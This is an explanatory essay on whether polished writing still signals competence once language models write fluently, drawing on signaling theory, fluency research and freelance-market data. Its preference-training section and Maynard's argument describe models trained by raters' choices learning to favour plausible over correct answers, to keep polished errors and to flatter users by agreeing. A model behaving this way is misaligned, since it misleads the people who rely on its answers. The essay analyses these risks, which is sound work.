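# Polish and competence in machine-written text: whether readers can still judge quality by how well something is written

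## How good writing came to stand for competence

Polish is the surface quality of a text, which includes fluent sentences, correct grammar, clear structure, tidy formatting and a confident tone. Readers have long treated it as evidence of competence, meaning the writer's knowledge, skill and care, or the correctness of the text when it is a single answer to a question. This inference was sensible, though never fully reliable, because writing well about a subject took effort and usually some understanding of it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce polished prose on almost any topic in seconds, whether or not the content is right.

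Suppose a town council wants to know whether heavier buses can use an old road bridge. An engineer spends a week on the question, measures the corrosion, and writes a two-page memo recommending a limit of 12 tonnes. A consultant who has never seen the bridge pastes the question into a chatbot and sends the council a memo with the same kind of headings and the same sober tone. It recommends 18 tonnes, based on a load standard that doesn't exist. The councillors are not engineers, and nearly everything they can observe for themselves is the same in both memos. What can they still learn from how well a memo reads, and if that has changed in the last few years, will they have noticed?

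Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, deliberately wrote accurate and invented academic summaries that matched in length, tone and scholarly style. One of the invented summaries dated the origin of silk to a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Invented material also appears in polished writing without anyone planning it. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the Australian member firm of the consultancy Deloitte would partly refund the government for a $290,000 report that cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. The report had been on a government website since July before Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, raised the alarm. Deloitte maintained that its corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations, according to Fortune (2025) in November, so the case is evidence that a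 professionally finished report can contain invented sources, but not that its advice was wrong. Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reported a similar accusation against another consultancy, involving up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies in one paper.

### Spence's model of a costly signal

The standard account of why polish could carry information comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell able workers from less able ones before hiring them. The employer can't see ability but can see education, which a worker chooses to acquire at some cost. To isolate education's role as a signal, Spence assumed that it doesn't make workers more productive. When the model is applied to writing, polish takes the place of education.

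There are two types of worker. A Group I worker produces 1 unit of value for the employer and a Group II worker produces 2. The burden of getting an amount y of education, counting money, time and tedium, is y for a Group I worker and y/2 for a Group II worker. The employer starts by guessing that anyone with at least some threshold amount t of education is worth 2 and anyone with less is worth 1, and pays wages to match.

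Given those wages, no worker has a reason to acquire anything other than zero or exactly t, since any other amount costs more and earns nothing extra. A Group I worker gets 1 by staying out and 2 − t by acquiring the education, and so stays out if t is more than 1. A Group II worker compares 1 with 2 − t/2, and goes ahead if t is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. At t = 1.5, a Group I worker who imitated the able would end up with 0.5 instead of 1, while a Group II worker ends up with 1.25 instead of 1. The employer hires, watches what people produce, finds the hunch confirmed, and offers the same wages next year. Economists call this a separating equilibrium: the types behave differently, and nobody has a reason to change course. (The vocabulary came a little later. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information*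 (2001), the background paper to the Nobel prize that Spence shared, traces it to Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's work on insurance.)

Now suppose education costs everyone y. Both groups then face the same choice, so whatever the threshold, either everyone acquires the education or no one does. Suppose everyone does, and 60% of them are in Group I. The employer can't tell them apart, so it pays each the average, 1.4. This is a pooling equilibrium, and it can last if the employer assumes that an applicant without education is worth only 1. Skipping education would then lower a worker's wage by 0.4, so everyone will go on acquiring it as long as it costs less than that. Spence pointed out that a job requirement can survive in this way while conveying no information. The same could easily be true of polished prose, which may stay compulsory long after it has stopped being informative,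 because a clumsy memo still counts against its writer.

A signal stays reliable only if it is more expensive or difficult for fakers to send than for honest people, a rule Stafford borrows from evolutionary biology in *When trusted signals collapse*. Expense alone isn't enough. In the pooling case, every worker pays for the education, so the employer can't use it to tell them apart. Heavy cream paper costs an incompetent engineer as much as it costs a good one. But a technical question that a bridge engineer can answer in ten seconds, and that nobody else could answer in a day, is an excellent signal even though answering it takes the engineer almost no effort.

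The difference in cost between able and less able writers also has to be large enough relative to the reward. Suppose experts keep an edge with a chatbot because they write better instructions and spend less time fixing the result. If the chatbot cuts both groups' costs to a tenth, to y/10 and y/20, the able writer's cost is still half the other's. But at the old threshold of 1.5, a less able (Group I) writer now spends only 0.15 to gain 1, and so will do it. In Spence's algebra, the sorting returns only if readers raise the threshold to somewhere between 10 and 20. Employers could perhaps keep asking for more schooling, but a two-page memo has only so much grammar to get right, so a proportional fall in costs can destroy this particular signal almost as thoroughly as an equal one.

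Before chatbots, writing plausibly met Spence's condition in many settings, meaning that abler people found it easier to produce the signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, a study of applications on the job site Freelancer.com, Galdin and Silbert (2025) assume that able workers find it easier to write a tailored proposal. But the link between polish and ability was always loose. Spence noted that the difficulty of producing a signal can depend on one kind of ability and not another. An excellent engineer writing in a third language has to work harder for polished prose than a glib generalist does, so readers who relied on polish were underrating that engineer long before chatbots.

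Using polish to signal competence was also wasteful. With the threshold at 1.5, an able worker nets 1.25, less than the 1.4 everyone would get if nobody signalled. Easily produced polish therefore has some benefit even for the people whose competence it used to signal, but it hurts readers who need to know which memo to believe.

### Cue validity and cue use

Spence's employer eventually finds out who was productive, but the councillors could allow 18-tonne buses over the bridge, see it stand for years, and still not know whether the memo was sound. This matters because what a feature of a text is worth can differ from what readers make of it.

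Psychologists describe this with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed to study perception and others later extended to judgement in general. As Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, a person who wants to judge something they can't observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather or a patient's intelligence, relies on cues they can observe, each of them an imperfect guide. The model links each cue to the truth on one side of the lens and to the person's judgement on the other. The strength of the first link is the cue's validity (Brunswik's followers say "ecological validity"), and the strength of the second is cue use, the weight the person gives to the cue.

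Researchers measure how well a feature predicts a quality separately from how much judges rely on that feature. In a 1955 study that Kaufmann and colleagues use as their illustration, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists each estimate the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to a Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond also had the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, so he could calculate how closely each feature followed measured IQ and how closely each clinician's estimates followed that feature. A clinician can rely heavily on a nearly worthless feature and ignore a good one. The median correlation between the clinicians' estimates and the test scores was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match.

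Language models change how often incompetent writers produce clean text, but this does not by itself change how much weight readers give to clean text. Readers need some reason to adjust that weight, and the obvious one is feedback on whether the answers they judged were correct. Spence's equilibria depend on such feedback. Employers hire repeatedly and see the results, so a mistaken belief doesn't last. Spence observed that where no results come in, nothing contradicts the belief and it persists.

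Readers may still give polish as much weight as they used to, or they may have heard that chatbots make things up and discounted it for that reason alone, perhaps by too much. Polish now predicts competence less well, but under this framework it doesn't follow that readers rely on it less, so their reliance has to be measured.

### Why easy reading feels true

People tend to treat the ease with which they take something in as a sign that it is true. Psychologists call this felt ease processing fluency, and it is a reason to expect readers to keep giving weight to polish, even if they don't think about the effort behind it.

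Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, review experiments on what makes people judge a statement true. In the classic experiment, which Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published in 1977, people heard forty statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false, and rated each from 1, definitely false, to 7, definitely true. At a later session they rated forty more, half of them repeats, and gave the repeats higher ratings than the new ones. Psychologists call this the truth effect. It appears even when people do not recognise the statement, so it does not depend on remembering having heard it. Other features of a statement can produce the effect too. Reber and Schwarz showed people sentences such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a screen, and people called them true more often when the contrast with the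 background was strong than when it was moderate. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people believed an aphorism more readily when it rhymed.

The effect is modest. In one of Unkelbach and Stahl's experiments, 71 students judged 120 difficult statements, half of which they had seen half an hour earlier. They called about 59% of the repeated statements true, where 50% would have meant that familiarity had no effect. Most of this research also concerns single sentences, and the contrast of letters on a screen is very different from the organisation of a memo. Zhang and colleagues explicitly extend the idea from ease of reading to polished presentation, which seems a reasonable guess because coherent, well-formed text is easier to read.

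Reber and Unkelbach argue that it is reasonable to trust fluent statements, meaning those that are easy to process, so long as most of the statements a person meets are true. They have some grounds for this, since speakers mostly say what they believe. A question such as the height of the Great Pyramid also has many wrong answers and only one right one, so the right one should come up more often and grow more familiar. Their formal argument uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They assume that true and false statements become fluent at the same rate. The fluency terms then cancel, and the probability that a fluent statement is true equals the share of true statements among all those the person has met. If that share is above half, a person who believes fluent statements will be right more often than one who tosses a coin.

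This defence is weaker than it first appears. If true and false statements are equally fluent, fluency doesn't help readers tell them apart, and the habit of believing fluent statements works because most statements they meet are true. In Reber and Unkelbach's own illustration, 90% of fluent statements are true. A person who believes 60% of them at random judges 58% correctly, while a person who believes them all judges 90% correctly.

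Ease can be a better guide to truth than that only if truth itself makes statements easier to process. *Truth feels easy* tested this in five experiments with 712 participants. People found statements easier to read when they knew them to be true, but not when they had no idea whether the statements were true. Ease may therefore reflect knowledge for a reader who already knows the subject, but the councillors with their two memos do not.

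People can also unlearn the habit of trusting what is easy to read, at least in a laboratory. Unkelbach trained people on obviously true or false statements (such as "A day has 24 hours"), making the false ones easy to read and the true ones hard to read. When these people then judged unfamiliar statements, they trusted the hard-to-read ones more. The training varied ease of reading through colour contrast, but the reversal carried over to statements that were easier to process because they had been repeated. People can thus adjust quite readily to a change in how ease of reading relates to truth when feedback is immediate and clear, but readers of memos seldom get such feedback.

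### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much is at stake. Suppose that 40% of the people who write memos on some subject are competent. Of the competent, 80% write polished text; of the rest, 20% do. The chance that a polished memo comes from a competent writer is the number of polished memos by competent writers divided by the number of all polished memos:

(0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73%

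Language models then arrive. Nobody becomes more or less competent, but now 95% of competent writers and 90% of the others turn in polished text:

(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.38 / 0.92 ≈ 41%

A reader who knows only that 40% of writers are competent would put the chance that a memo's writer is competent at 40%. Seeing that the memo is polished now raises that estimate by about one point. A reader who still uses the old rule would estimate 73%, which is 31 points too high.

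| | Before language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all memos that are polished | 44% | 92% |
| Chance that a polished memo has a competent writer | 73% | 41% |
| Chance that an unpolished memo has a competent writer | 14% | 25% |
| How often polish picks out the competent writer from a pair | 80% | 52.5% |

The last row shows how often a reader would pick a competent writer's memo over someone else's by choosing the more polished one and tossing a coin when they look equally good. Tossing a coin every time would give 50%.

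The reader who keeps the old rule has two separate problems. The first is calibration, which is how closely the reader's confidence that writers are competent matches how often they are. Across all the memos, polished and unpolished, that confidence has risen to an average of 68%, while the true figure has stayed at 40%. The second is discrimination, the ability to tell competent writers from incompetent ones regardless of the average level of trust, which has dropped from 80% to little better than chance.

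A warning might fix the reader's calibration on average, by lowering the estimate for polished memos from 73% to 41%. But the reader still couldn't tell which of the two bridge memos to act on. General scepticism lowers trust in both memos equally, so the reader would need some other cue to choose between them.

Readers can also become well calibrated by accident. Suppose chatbots improve so that 70% of memos are sound instead of 40%, while the rates of polish among sound memos and among unsound memos stay the same as in the second calculation. A polished memo is then sound 71% of the time, so a reader who still assumes the old figure of 73% is very nearly calibrated, but is no better than before at spotting unsound memos. An experiment could easily miss this if it measures only how much people trust machine text, and not whether they trust the right parts of it.

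### How raters' habits enter the models

Some readers' habits affect far more than the councillors' one bridge, because the developers of language models use human judgements to shape what the models write. In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards the answers that raters prefer, where a rater is anyone whose judgement of a text somebody records and uses. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two answers to the same question and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train another model, the reward model, which scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater would pick. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. Nobody has to check the facts during this process, so the reward model learns about correctness only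 from the raters' choices. If raters choose a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one 60% of the time, the wrong answer scores higher under the usual formula by the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.4, and training pushes the model towards answers like it. Zhang and colleagues cite research by others to argue that this kind of training can put plausibility ahead of truth. The strength of the push depends on how much weight raters really give to polish, and it should matter less in mathematics or programming, where a developer can often have a computer check the answer instead. Where the push does operate, it makes wrong answers more likely to be polished. In the worked example, polish became nearly useless to the reader because the share of wrong answers that were polished rose from 20% to 90%.

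## Three views of what cheap polish does to readers

Preference training rewards polished errors only to the extent that raters do, and people disagree about whether raters, or readers in general, still judge text by its polish. Some think readers are stuck in this habit even though it no longer works (the trap view). Others think readers who lose by trusting polish will stop trusting it, as they have with many other empty signals (the vigilance view). Still others think little was lost, because polish was an unfair guide even when it worked, and what matters is whether the text itself is good (the output view).

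### The trap view

Zhang and colleagues describe a "Fluency Trap", in which readers still trust fluent text as if it took effort to write, although AI systems can now produce it easily, whether or not it is true. Readers also rate accurate text lower once they learn that an AI wrote it, so they trust some text too much and other text too little. Zhang and colleagues argue that the break between fluency and truth became a "structural inevitability", rather than a passing defect of early chatbots, once good prose was easy to produce and developers trained models on human preferences, which tend to favour plausible text.

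*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) argues that readers may not discount a chatbot's polish, even though they already know how to ignore other signals that anyone can produce. People ignore a café sign that says "best coffee in town" because they can see that anyone could have painted it and that the owner wants their money. They can't see how easily a chatbot wrote its answer, which looks like the result of knowledge and effort because a person would have needed both to write it. The chatbot also earns no commission when the reader believes it, though the company behind it may profit. And unlike an advertisement, the answer deals with the reader's own question, which takes time and attention when a person does it.

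Maynard calls features such as fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals". They are honest because the system really has them, and non-signals because they don't indicate what they would in a person. A careful listener may catch a slip by a con man pretending to be an expert, but a chatbot's fluency is real, so there is no pretense to detect.

A chatbot's errors also look much like its correct answers. An article in Scientific American compares chatbots to a doctor who has never examined a body but has read millions of patient reports and knows how a diagnosis sounds. Such a doctor's wrong diagnoses would be as well phrased as the right ones. Maynard thinks this matters because people look for reasons to doubt what they hear, and provisionally accept it if they find none. People who don't know the answer usually give listeners some reasons for doubt by hesitating or hedging, and a doctor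 might refer the patient to a specialist. Maynard thinks language models have no such mechanism. That seems too strong, since developers can train a model to decline questions it can't answer, but the argument still works if a model's tone often stays the same when it doesn't know the answer.

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a paper on simulations in which language models stand in for people, offers a way to measure a closely related error. In simplified notation, the measure is

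E[S | V = 0]

where S is the plausibility score that a judge gives to the model's account of a decision, and V = 0 means that the decision was in fact invalid. The formula gives the average plausibility of invalid decisions. A high figure looks like proof that judges fall for good wording, but the paper concedes that it can't separate judges under an illusion from judges who are merely lenient. Someone who gives everything 8 out of 10 would produce an average of 8 without paying the wording any attention. To show that polish is what misleads people, a researcher has to show them the same wrong answer in polished and in plain form. If the polished version gets 8 and the plain one 5, polish is worth 3 points. If both get 8, it is worth nothing and the judges are just easy to please.

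People who hold the trap view expect training to make matters worse, because raters can only penalise the errors they notice. Suppose a model makes 200 mistakes on a set of questions, 100 in clumsy prose and 100 in polished prose. Raters spot most of the clumsy ones, and training removes 90 of those but only 50 of the polished ones. The model is now far more accurate, but 50 of its 60 remaining mistakes are polished, which makes them harder to spot. Maynard makes a similar point about flattery. Raters like answers that agree with them, so training produces models that agree. The agreement has no hidden motive, so readers see none of the signs that give away a human flatterer.

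Maynard presents this as a hypothesis and lists conditions under which it should fail. Readers should do better when they have been warned, know the decision is important, know the subject, compare several sources, or have repeatedly caught the chatbot making mistakes. The councillors meet at least two of these conditions, because they have two conflicting memos to compare and know that the decision about the bridge is important. The danger is greater for someone who asks a chatbot a question in passing and remembers the answer. Maynard also speculates that educated users may be more exposed, because they use chatbots more, trust themselves to notice errors, and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. But Maynard admits that their practice with chatbots could equally make them better judges.

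### The vigilance view

The main theoretical opposition to this view comes from work on epistemic vigilance, which Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) describe in *Epistemic Vigilance* as a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They start from the premise that communication must, on average, benefit both speakers and listeners, or one side would stop taking part. Since people rely on one another's word for almost everything, they must place their trust well enough, on the whole, to benefit from listening.

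Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of the paper's seven authors, explained the evolutionary side of the argument in an early 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs are near. Sick or lame gazelles can't do this, so the dogs have reason to treat the display as a sign of fitness. By contrast, nestlings all scream for food as loudly as they can, so their mother can't tell from the noise which of them needs it most. Mercier thinks our ancestors were probably wary rather than gullible, like chimpanzees, which usually ignore a person who points to help them find something. Humans came to accept far more from one another because they had ways of checking what they were told.

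Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without fear of a collision, but they track where the others are going, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive. On this account, vigilance makes trust possible and runs all the time at a low level.

Some of the checks are about whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. Others are about whether the content fits what the listener already believes. If Lucy mentions that Gil is 22, and the listener believed that Gil was a doctor, the listener has to either doubt Lucy or revise that belief, because medical training takes years. Sperber and colleagues argue that this kind of check takes very little effort, since understanding a sentence already brings the relevant beliefs to mind.

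Mercier (2020), in *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that people are pretty good at deciding whom to trust and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail. Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation* quotes the book's thesis that people lean towards resisting new ideas, and that changing their minds takes long-established trust, demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. Polish is not prominent among these requirements, so if the thesis is right, a machine that improves only the prose adds rather little persuasive power.

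Skilled writing has also been for sale for a long time. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mercier guessed that the gap between an untrained writer and an experienced journalist is larger than the gap between the journalist and the best possible language model. Readers have therefore already met most of the well-written persuasion they will ever meet. Mercier thinks they judge a text by who vouches for it and would suffer if it turned out to be false. People know that photographs are easy to fake but still broadly believe those in a reputable newspaper. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) apply this view to generative AI in *Misinformation reloaded* and conclude that fears about its effect on misinformation are overblown. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, better quality may not even help people who spread falsehoods, because it can make their content look less authentic.

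Economists can reach a similar conclusion from losses alone, without evolutionary theory. In the earlier example, a polished memo came from a competent writer 73% of the time before language models and 41% of the time afterwards. Suppose a competent writer's memo is worth £1,000 to a buyer and anyone else's is worth nothing. The buyer could once pay about £730 for a polished memo and break even. A polished memo is now worth about £410 on average, so a buyer who still pays £730 loses more than £300 on each one. Sooner or later this buyer will offer less, stop buying, or lose out to a rival who has already noticed the drop in value. The losses are enough to cause this even if the buyer doesn't understand language models and never finds out which memos were bad.

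But the price falls for everyone, so a competent writer whose memo is worth the full £1,000 now also gets £410. This kind of adjustment makes the buyer's estimates right on average (calibration) but doesn't help the buyer tell good memos from bad ones (discrimination).

It also depends on somebody keeping track of the losses, and Mercier gave 80,000 Hours a good explanation of why people sometimes can't. Useless medical treatments survive because most illnesses get better by themselves, so almost any treatment seems to work. Nobody believes that holy water repairs computers, because a broken computer doesn't fix itself. Some chatbot mistakes are just as easy to notice, since a user can see within seconds that a program won't run. But a mistake in the council's weight limit may go unnoticed for years, as a useless treatment can.

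Readers may also be watching for the wrong thing. Sperber and colleagues think the main danger in relying on other people lies in their interests, not their competence, since other people are mistaken about as often as we are. With a chatbot it is nearly the reverse. There is usually no intention to deceive, yet the answer may cite a load standard that doesn't exist, which a well-meaning engineer would be unlikely to do. The councillors can't catch the error by checking the answer against what they already believe, because they have no beliefs about load standards. Polish is also an obvious source of the general impressions of competence that, as Sperber and colleagues concede, people often rely on because it takes effort to fit their trust to each speaker, topic and occasion.

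A company that sells a chatbot suffers if the chatbot is often wrong, so readers can infer something about its average answer from the company's name. But the company's reputation doesn't help them tell which answers are right, because the same name is on all of them.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts Mercier's claim that people are discerning, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Mercier also told 80,000 Hours that language models were outside his expertise, so the confident conclusion about them comes from research on people. People check a person they are talking to much better than they check an idea that everyone seems to accept, so Sperber and colleagues call their own picture of vigilance across whole populations "somewhat grim" and put more hope in institutions such as courts, peer review and professional certification. The vigilance view is therefore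 more convincing for a profession or market with some means of catching errors than for one person alone with a chatbot.

### The output view

If readers keep judging quality by polish, or stop but have nothing to replace it with, how bad that is depends on why people wanted the writing. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes three functions that the work of producing a text can serve.

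- **Evidence.** The text reveals something about its writer that is otherwise hard to observe. An essay shows what a student knows, and a carefully tailored email to a professor shows real interest in the professor's work.
- **Formation.** The work changes the writer. The same essay teaches the student to construct an argument, and a judge who has to give written reasons may think harder about the case.
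- **Constitution.** The work is part of what makes the thing what it is. In 2022, people who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies of a book by Bob Dylan discovered that a machine had produced the signatures. The ink looked right, but they had paid for something that Dylan had personally signed.

Whether readers can judge quality by polish is only a question about evidence. A student who leaves the essay to a chatbot may learn nothing, and a condolence letter may lose its point if nobody thought about the bereaved while writing it. Those losses would remain even if every reader could always tell whether a text was correct.

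Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour contrast all three functions with an "output-oriented account", which values a practice only for the texts it produces. On this account, nothing is lost if a machine can produce an equally good text. They don't endorse this position, but they expect institutions to drift into it, partly because outputs are easy to see. The account seems to fit mathematics best, since a proof is valid whoever found it. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour mention the recent announcement of an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, responded that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. That worry is about formation and doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

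Fairness is another argument for making polish easier to get. Polish never measured competence alone, because it also depended on schooling, free time, and whether the writer had grown up with the right kind of English. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), a written discussion among sociolinguists, Iker Erdocia points out that many speakers of non-standard English find it hard to meet the idealised standard of academic prose. AI tools can be particularly useful to them, to early-career researchers, and to people whose institutions give them little support. Maria Kuteeva adds that a beginner can now ask a chatbot what journal reviewers usually complain about, which used to be insiders' knowledge. Mercier similarly told 80,000 Hours that a blogger or a very local newspaper may have an important story but lack the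 time or money to tell it well. A good bridge engineer who writes in a third language would also benefit, since poor grammar would no longer make the council doubt the engineer's calculations.

Reber and Unkelbach's defence of trusting fluent statements also applies to chatbots if they are nearly always right, so the case for trusting them gets stronger as they become more competent. At 98% accuracy, someone who believes 1,000 answers will be wrong 20 times, which may well be less often than they would have been without help. That error rate would be excellent for recipes but worrying for bridge design, particularly because the wrong answers would look like all the others.

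Readers often can't tell how good the output is, which is a problem for the output view. Anyone can run a program to see what it does, or decide whether a birthday poem is charming. But the council already cares only about whether the weight limit in its memo is correct, and it looked at polish because it had no way to check the limit. Telling the councillors to judge the content on its merits doesn't give them a way to do so.

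The gain in fairness is also uncertain. Erdocia is agnostic about claims that AI democratises publishing. In the same discussion in Ugwuanyi and colleagues, Christian Mair observes that language models in effect use only US standard English when they write formally, so the tools may help writers meet a narrower standard without making readers more tolerant of other varieties. Readers may also begin to think less of people whose prose sounds machine-written. Esther Airemionkhale, a doctoral researcher, removes words such as "delve" and "underscore" in case a reviewer thinks a chatbot wrote them. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour note that the mere availability of AI makes a text weaker evidence of its writer's abilities, and this harms even writers who never use a chatbot. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, expect that when researchers hand much of their work to AI agents,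 access to research will broaden, but there will also be a flood of papers, "polished mediocrity" and an erosion of trust.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement comes from having different readers in mind. Maynard is thinking of a person talking with a chatbot, the economists are thinking of a repeat buyer, and the output view suits a reader who can check the result. But the views also differ on questions of fact.

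One is how well polish ever indicated competence. In the worked example, 80% of competent writers and 20% of the rest produced polished text, and a reader who picked the more polished of two memos found the competent writer 80% of the time. In general, this success rate is 50% plus half the gap between the two percentages. If the true figures before language models were 50% and 40%, because polish mostly reflected schooling and native language, the success rate was only 55%. Language models lower it to 52.5% in the example, which would be a drop of 2.5 percentage points rather than 27.5. The output view is much easier to accept if the true figures were closer to 50% and 40%.

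Polish might also still be some guide to whether a machine's answer is right. If models write less smoothly or less confidently when they are wrong, readers who judge by polish are misled only a little, or not at all. If training has removed the clumsy errors and left the polished ones, polish is close to useless as a guide, and more polished answers may even be more likely to be wrong.

On the vigilance view, reliance on polish should fade among people who bear the consequences of their mistakes. A paid annotator who prefers a polished wrong answer usually loses nothing by it. If annotators still reward polish, that would be only weak evidence against Mercier, because buyers and employers may not do the same. It would still harm the models, because developers train them on annotators' choices.

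The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether readers can relearn. Maynard thinks that much of vigilance is learned, as when people came to distrust advertising over the twentieth century. Mercier expects readers to stop listening to anyone who keeps misleading them. Both think relearning depends on feedback, but they disagree about how often readers discover that they were wrong. They may also disagree about whether machine text contains any cue worth learning. If it doesn't, feedback can only teach people to believe less of everything. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, suggested that in a bad case people would stop changing their minds, and Mercier agreed. Those readers would not be misled by the invented load standard, but they would not learn from the engineer's measurements either.

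A new cue would also have to stay reliable. Suppose readers notice that good answers tend to name their sources. People who write with chatbots will start asking for sources, raters will reward answers that have them, and models will supply them whether or not the sources exist. Under Spence's condition, the new cue, like the old one, remains reliable only if it stays sufficiently harder to produce for a writer who is wrong than for one who is right. A named person with a reputation to lose could meet that condition, provided somebody eventually finds out whether the text was true.

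## What happened to the signal in job applications and research papers

How much readers lost when polished writing became easy to produce depends on how well polish had indicated a human writer's competence. There were signs long before chatbots that it could be a very poor guide. In the early 1970s, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on game theory to people who trained health professionals. They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He knew nothing about the subject, and the researchers had coached him to fill the talk with contradictions and invented words. The 55 people who saw it, live or on film, mostly gave it good marks. But they weren't experts in game theory, and no comparison group heard a sound lecture delivered equally well. *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973) is therefore evidence that a confident manner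 can hide a lack of content, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

In 2005, three MIT students wrote SCIgen, a program that assembles computer science papers from stock phrases and adds graphs and references. A conference accepted one of the program's papers without review, and by 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE were withdrawing more than 120 such papers. Probably nobody had read them before publication, since any computer scientist would have noticed the nonsense within a page.

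Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, replaced words in application essays with longer synonyms. This made readers less willing to admit the applicants, and in related experiments readers judged writers less intelligent when they used needlessly long words. Complexity should therefore not be treated as a form of polish, since it does not reliably make a writer look competent.

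### The price of a tailored application

These cases show that polish can fail as a guide to quality. Measuring how well it usually works requires many texts by ordinary writers and a separate record of how good those writers were. Galdin and Silbert had both in data from Freelancer.com, an online job market. The data covered about 61,000 small coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them. Each applicant names a price, called a bid, and writes a short proposal.

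Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions covered tailoring: whether the applicant had read the job post, avoided boilerplate, understood the goal, understood the difficulty, and offered a plan. The other four covered qualities that an applicant could reuse in any proposal: relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got nothing for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. The researchers measured effort by the time between opening the job post and submitting the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

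In one example, an employer wanted an online shop where customers could design their own blankets. One applicant spent about half a minute on a proposal that promised exactly the functionality needed and listed several web tools. It scored 6. Another applicant spent just over two minutes on a proposal that mentioned the blanket colours, the added text and the customers' photos, and asked to discuss whether the job needed a private app. It scored 14.8, although its English was shaky. The score depends far more on evidence that the applicant read the job post than on polish.

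Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers favored applicants whose proposals scored higher. Galdin and Silbert estimated how an applicant's chance of winning a job depended on the proposal's score, the bid, the worker's reputation on the site, and a few other things the employer could see. A score one standard deviation higher (about 3 points, a fairly typical difference between two applicants) improved the chance as much as cutting the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $150.

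Most of that was for tailoring, a sign of care that took a minute or two to produce. A standard deviation of tailoring was worth about $27, compared with about $7 for a standard deviation of the four reusable qualities. Galdin and Silbert describe the smaller value as statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the estimate in their appendix is about seven times its standard error. Either way, clear English and a professional tone mattered little to these employers even before language models.

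| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| What one standard deviation of score was worth | $26 | $15 |
| What one point of score was worth | about $9 | about $3 |
| Extra chance of a five-star finish for each point of score, among hired workers | 1.7 percentage points | none that the data can detect |

Freelancer.com launched an AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals from the tool averaged 11.9 points, which used to be an exceptional score. Applicants' scores also became more varied, so the value of a standard deviation fell less than the value of a point.

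The five-star figures measure the cue's validity, and the dollar figures measure how much employers used it. Validity fell to about zero. That estimate comes from only 1,659 hired workers, but its margin of error is around half a percentage point either way, so it rules out the old figure comfortably. Employers' use of the cue fell by about two fifths per standard deviation, or two thirds per point. They had adjusted a long way, but they were still paying something for a quality that no longer predicted good work. (Both five-star figures probably understate how informative proposals were. An employer who hires someone with a weak proposal has usually seen some other merit, and this hides part of the link.)

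The time applicants spent on a proposal still predicted good work about as well as before. Doubling it was associated with a chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating that was about 3 percentage points higher. But employers can't see how long a proposal took, and they could no longer infer it from the text. Before ChatGPT, the same worker's proposals were more tailored when they spent longer on them. Among proposals written with the AI tool, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring. For a job on a car finance website, one applicant spent half a minute using the tool and scored 14.8, while another spent more than two minutes writing without it and scored 10.9.

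This is good evidence for the vigilance view, and the change was quick. Three extra points used to raise an applicant's chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and dropped to about 10% after the platform launched its own tool.

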